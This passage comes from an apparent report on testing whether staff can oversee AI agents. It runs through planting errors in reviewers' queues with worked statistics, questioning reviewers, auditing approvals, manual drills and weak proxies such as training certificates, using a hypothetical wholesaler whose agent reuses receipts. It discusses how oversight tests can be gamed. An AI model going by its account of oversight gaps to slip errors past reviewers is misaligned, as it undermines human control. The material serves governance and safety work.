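However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including agents. Until they extend the guidance, deployers can apply the standard of effective challenge to their agents, but no bank supervisor requires them to.

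In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises firms to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools from the start, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends training the people who give that approval and checking that their oversight remains effective, since they may tire or come to trust the agent too much.

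### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put wrong actions into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer stops, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. At the wholesaler, a director could plant invoices with the wrong price, the wrong quantity or a receipt the firm has already used. The director would need to block these payments later in the process, so that the firm doesn't pay any invoices the reviewer misses.

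Suppose the accounts team catches 4 of 20 planted errors. Its estimated catch rate is 20 per cent, but chance may have affected the result, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. This calculation assumes that the team is equally likely to catch each error and that catching one does not affect its chance of catching another. The range is wide, but the firm can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 60 per cent.

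If the firm only wants to know whether a team is closer to 20 or 60 per cent, it can set a pass mark. The table shows how often chance would produce the wrong verdict.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 20% team passes | Chance that a 60% team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 32% |
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 17% |
| 20 | 8 | 3% | 2% |

Twenty errors are therefore enough to distinguish a team that catches 20 per cent of errors from one that catches 60 per cent, with little risk of a mistake. Ten might be enough if the firm can tolerate failing one good team in six. Comparing two teams takes more errors because chance affects both results. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same difference between them, each team would need roughly 23 to 28 errors, depending on the statistical method. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent would take nearly 400 errors per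 team, so a small firm can use this test to identify very weak oversight but not to measure the effect of a modest training course.

The overall catch rate can also obscure which kinds of error the team misses. Suppose the director planted five errors of each of four kinds, and the team caught four of the five wrong prices but none of the other fifteen errors. Its catch rate is still 20 per cent, but it seems competent at checking prices and likely to miss most errors of the other three kinds. If the director had planted twenty reused receipts instead, the interval would have been misleadingly narrow, because the test would have been close to asking one question twenty times.

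The firm should also count how many correct payments the team holds up, because a clerk who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors, warn the team or run the test in a quiet week. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted invoices, for example by an unfamiliar supplier name. Planting all twenty in one morning would probably make the clerks suspicious. Planting one each working day would take four weeks but disturb their routine less.

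Even an honest test covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. If nobody at the wholesaler knew that the agent could reuse a receipt, the director would not plant that error, and the team could score 100 per cent and still approve the April invoice. The firm can reduce this problem by basing planted errors on its own past mistakes and on incidents at other companies, but a firm with little prior knowledge will tend to write an easy test.

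### Asking reviewers for their reasons

A firm can pick a few approved actions at random and ask the reviewer what evidence they looked at, why it was sufficient and what would have made them refuse. This tests whether the reviewer understood the decision, even in a month when the agent makes no errors. The wholesaler's two clerks might both correctly approve the March payment for 600 valves, but only the experienced one would mention that the receipt must be a new one.

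Reviewers can game this test by repeating the agent's explanation or memorising a standard answer. The firm can make that harder by hiding the explanation and changing a fact in the case, for instance by asking whether the clerk would still pay if the firm had already used the receipt for another invoice. The person asking must know enough to judge the answer, and some experts make good decisions they struggle to explain. A reviewer who handles hundreds of approvals a day will also need to see the records again, so the answers will show what the reviewer understands but not whether they looked the first time.

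### Comparing decisions with what happened later

The bank guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and a firm can do the same with its reviewers' decisions. It has to check the actions they approved as well as the ones they refused, because checking only refusals would show how often the reviewers raise false alarms but not how many errors they miss.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk reviews 2,000 payments in a month and refuses 30, of which 18 turn out to contain errors. An accountant then thoroughly checks a random sample of 200 of the 1,970 payments the clerk approved and finds 2 errors. If the sample is typical, the clerk missed about 20 errors and caught just under half of the total. But with only two errors in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put her catch rate between 20 and 88 per cent. At five minutes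 a payment, the accountant would spend about 17 hours to get this imprecise estimate.

Unlike planted errors, these are the agent's real mistakes, including kinds nobody had thought of. The accountant still has to be able to recognise them, or wait for a stock count or a complaint to expose them. Managers can make the result look better by searching less thoroughly, or by recording a recovered overpayment as a supplier credit instead of an error. Reviewers can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, so the firm should also count false alarms.

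### Doing the work without the agent

In a drill, staff do the agent's task by hand on a batch of cases with known answers. This tests whether the firm still has the domain knowledge to do the work, and whether it could carry on if the agent failed. The wholesaler could run the first drill before it introduces the agent, then repeat it every six months with similar invoices to see whether its clerks are losing knowledge as Bainbridge feared. The drills also give the clerks some of the practice they would otherwise miss.

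People who do well in a drill may still be poor overseers. A clerk who would find the right receipt unaided might accept the wrong one when the agent has already marked it "matched". If clerks do well in the drill but miss most planted errors, they probably have enough domain knowledge, and the firm should look at their workload, the approval screen or their trust in the agent.

A manager can game a drill by choosing easy invoices, sending the best clerk or giving everyone a week to prepare. Staff can also secretly use another AI tool. The firm can prevent selective choices by drawing both the invoices and the clerks at random, and it can include people hired after the agent arrived. The wholesaler has no one who can program, so it could not hold a drill for its web shop, and there is good reason to doubt anyone there who approves the agent's code.

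### Why the usual evidence is weak

Firms more often cite evidence that is easier to collect. Approval counts are the easiest to produce, but a good reviewer and a poor one can have the same approval rate.

Training certificates show that people attended a course and perhaps passed a quiz. They may help a firm comply with Article 4, which now only requires deployers to support AI literacy. But in the Pakistani trial, faulty recommendations misled physicians who had all taken a course on AI. A certificate in AI is even weaker evidence that someone can oversee an agent if the knowledge they lack is about valves and suppliers.

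Researchers often measure absorptive capacity by asking managers how well their firm finds, understands and uses outside knowledge. The survey gives the whole firm one score, but the wholesaler can judge invoices well and can't judge code at all. The managers are also rating themselves, which is unreliable here, since the programmers felt confident even after missing a defect. If regulators or customers began to reward high scores, managers would have a reason to answer more generously. A firm with a high score may well be better at overseeing agents, but the score alone can't show it, because managers can answer every question without anyone checking the agent's work.
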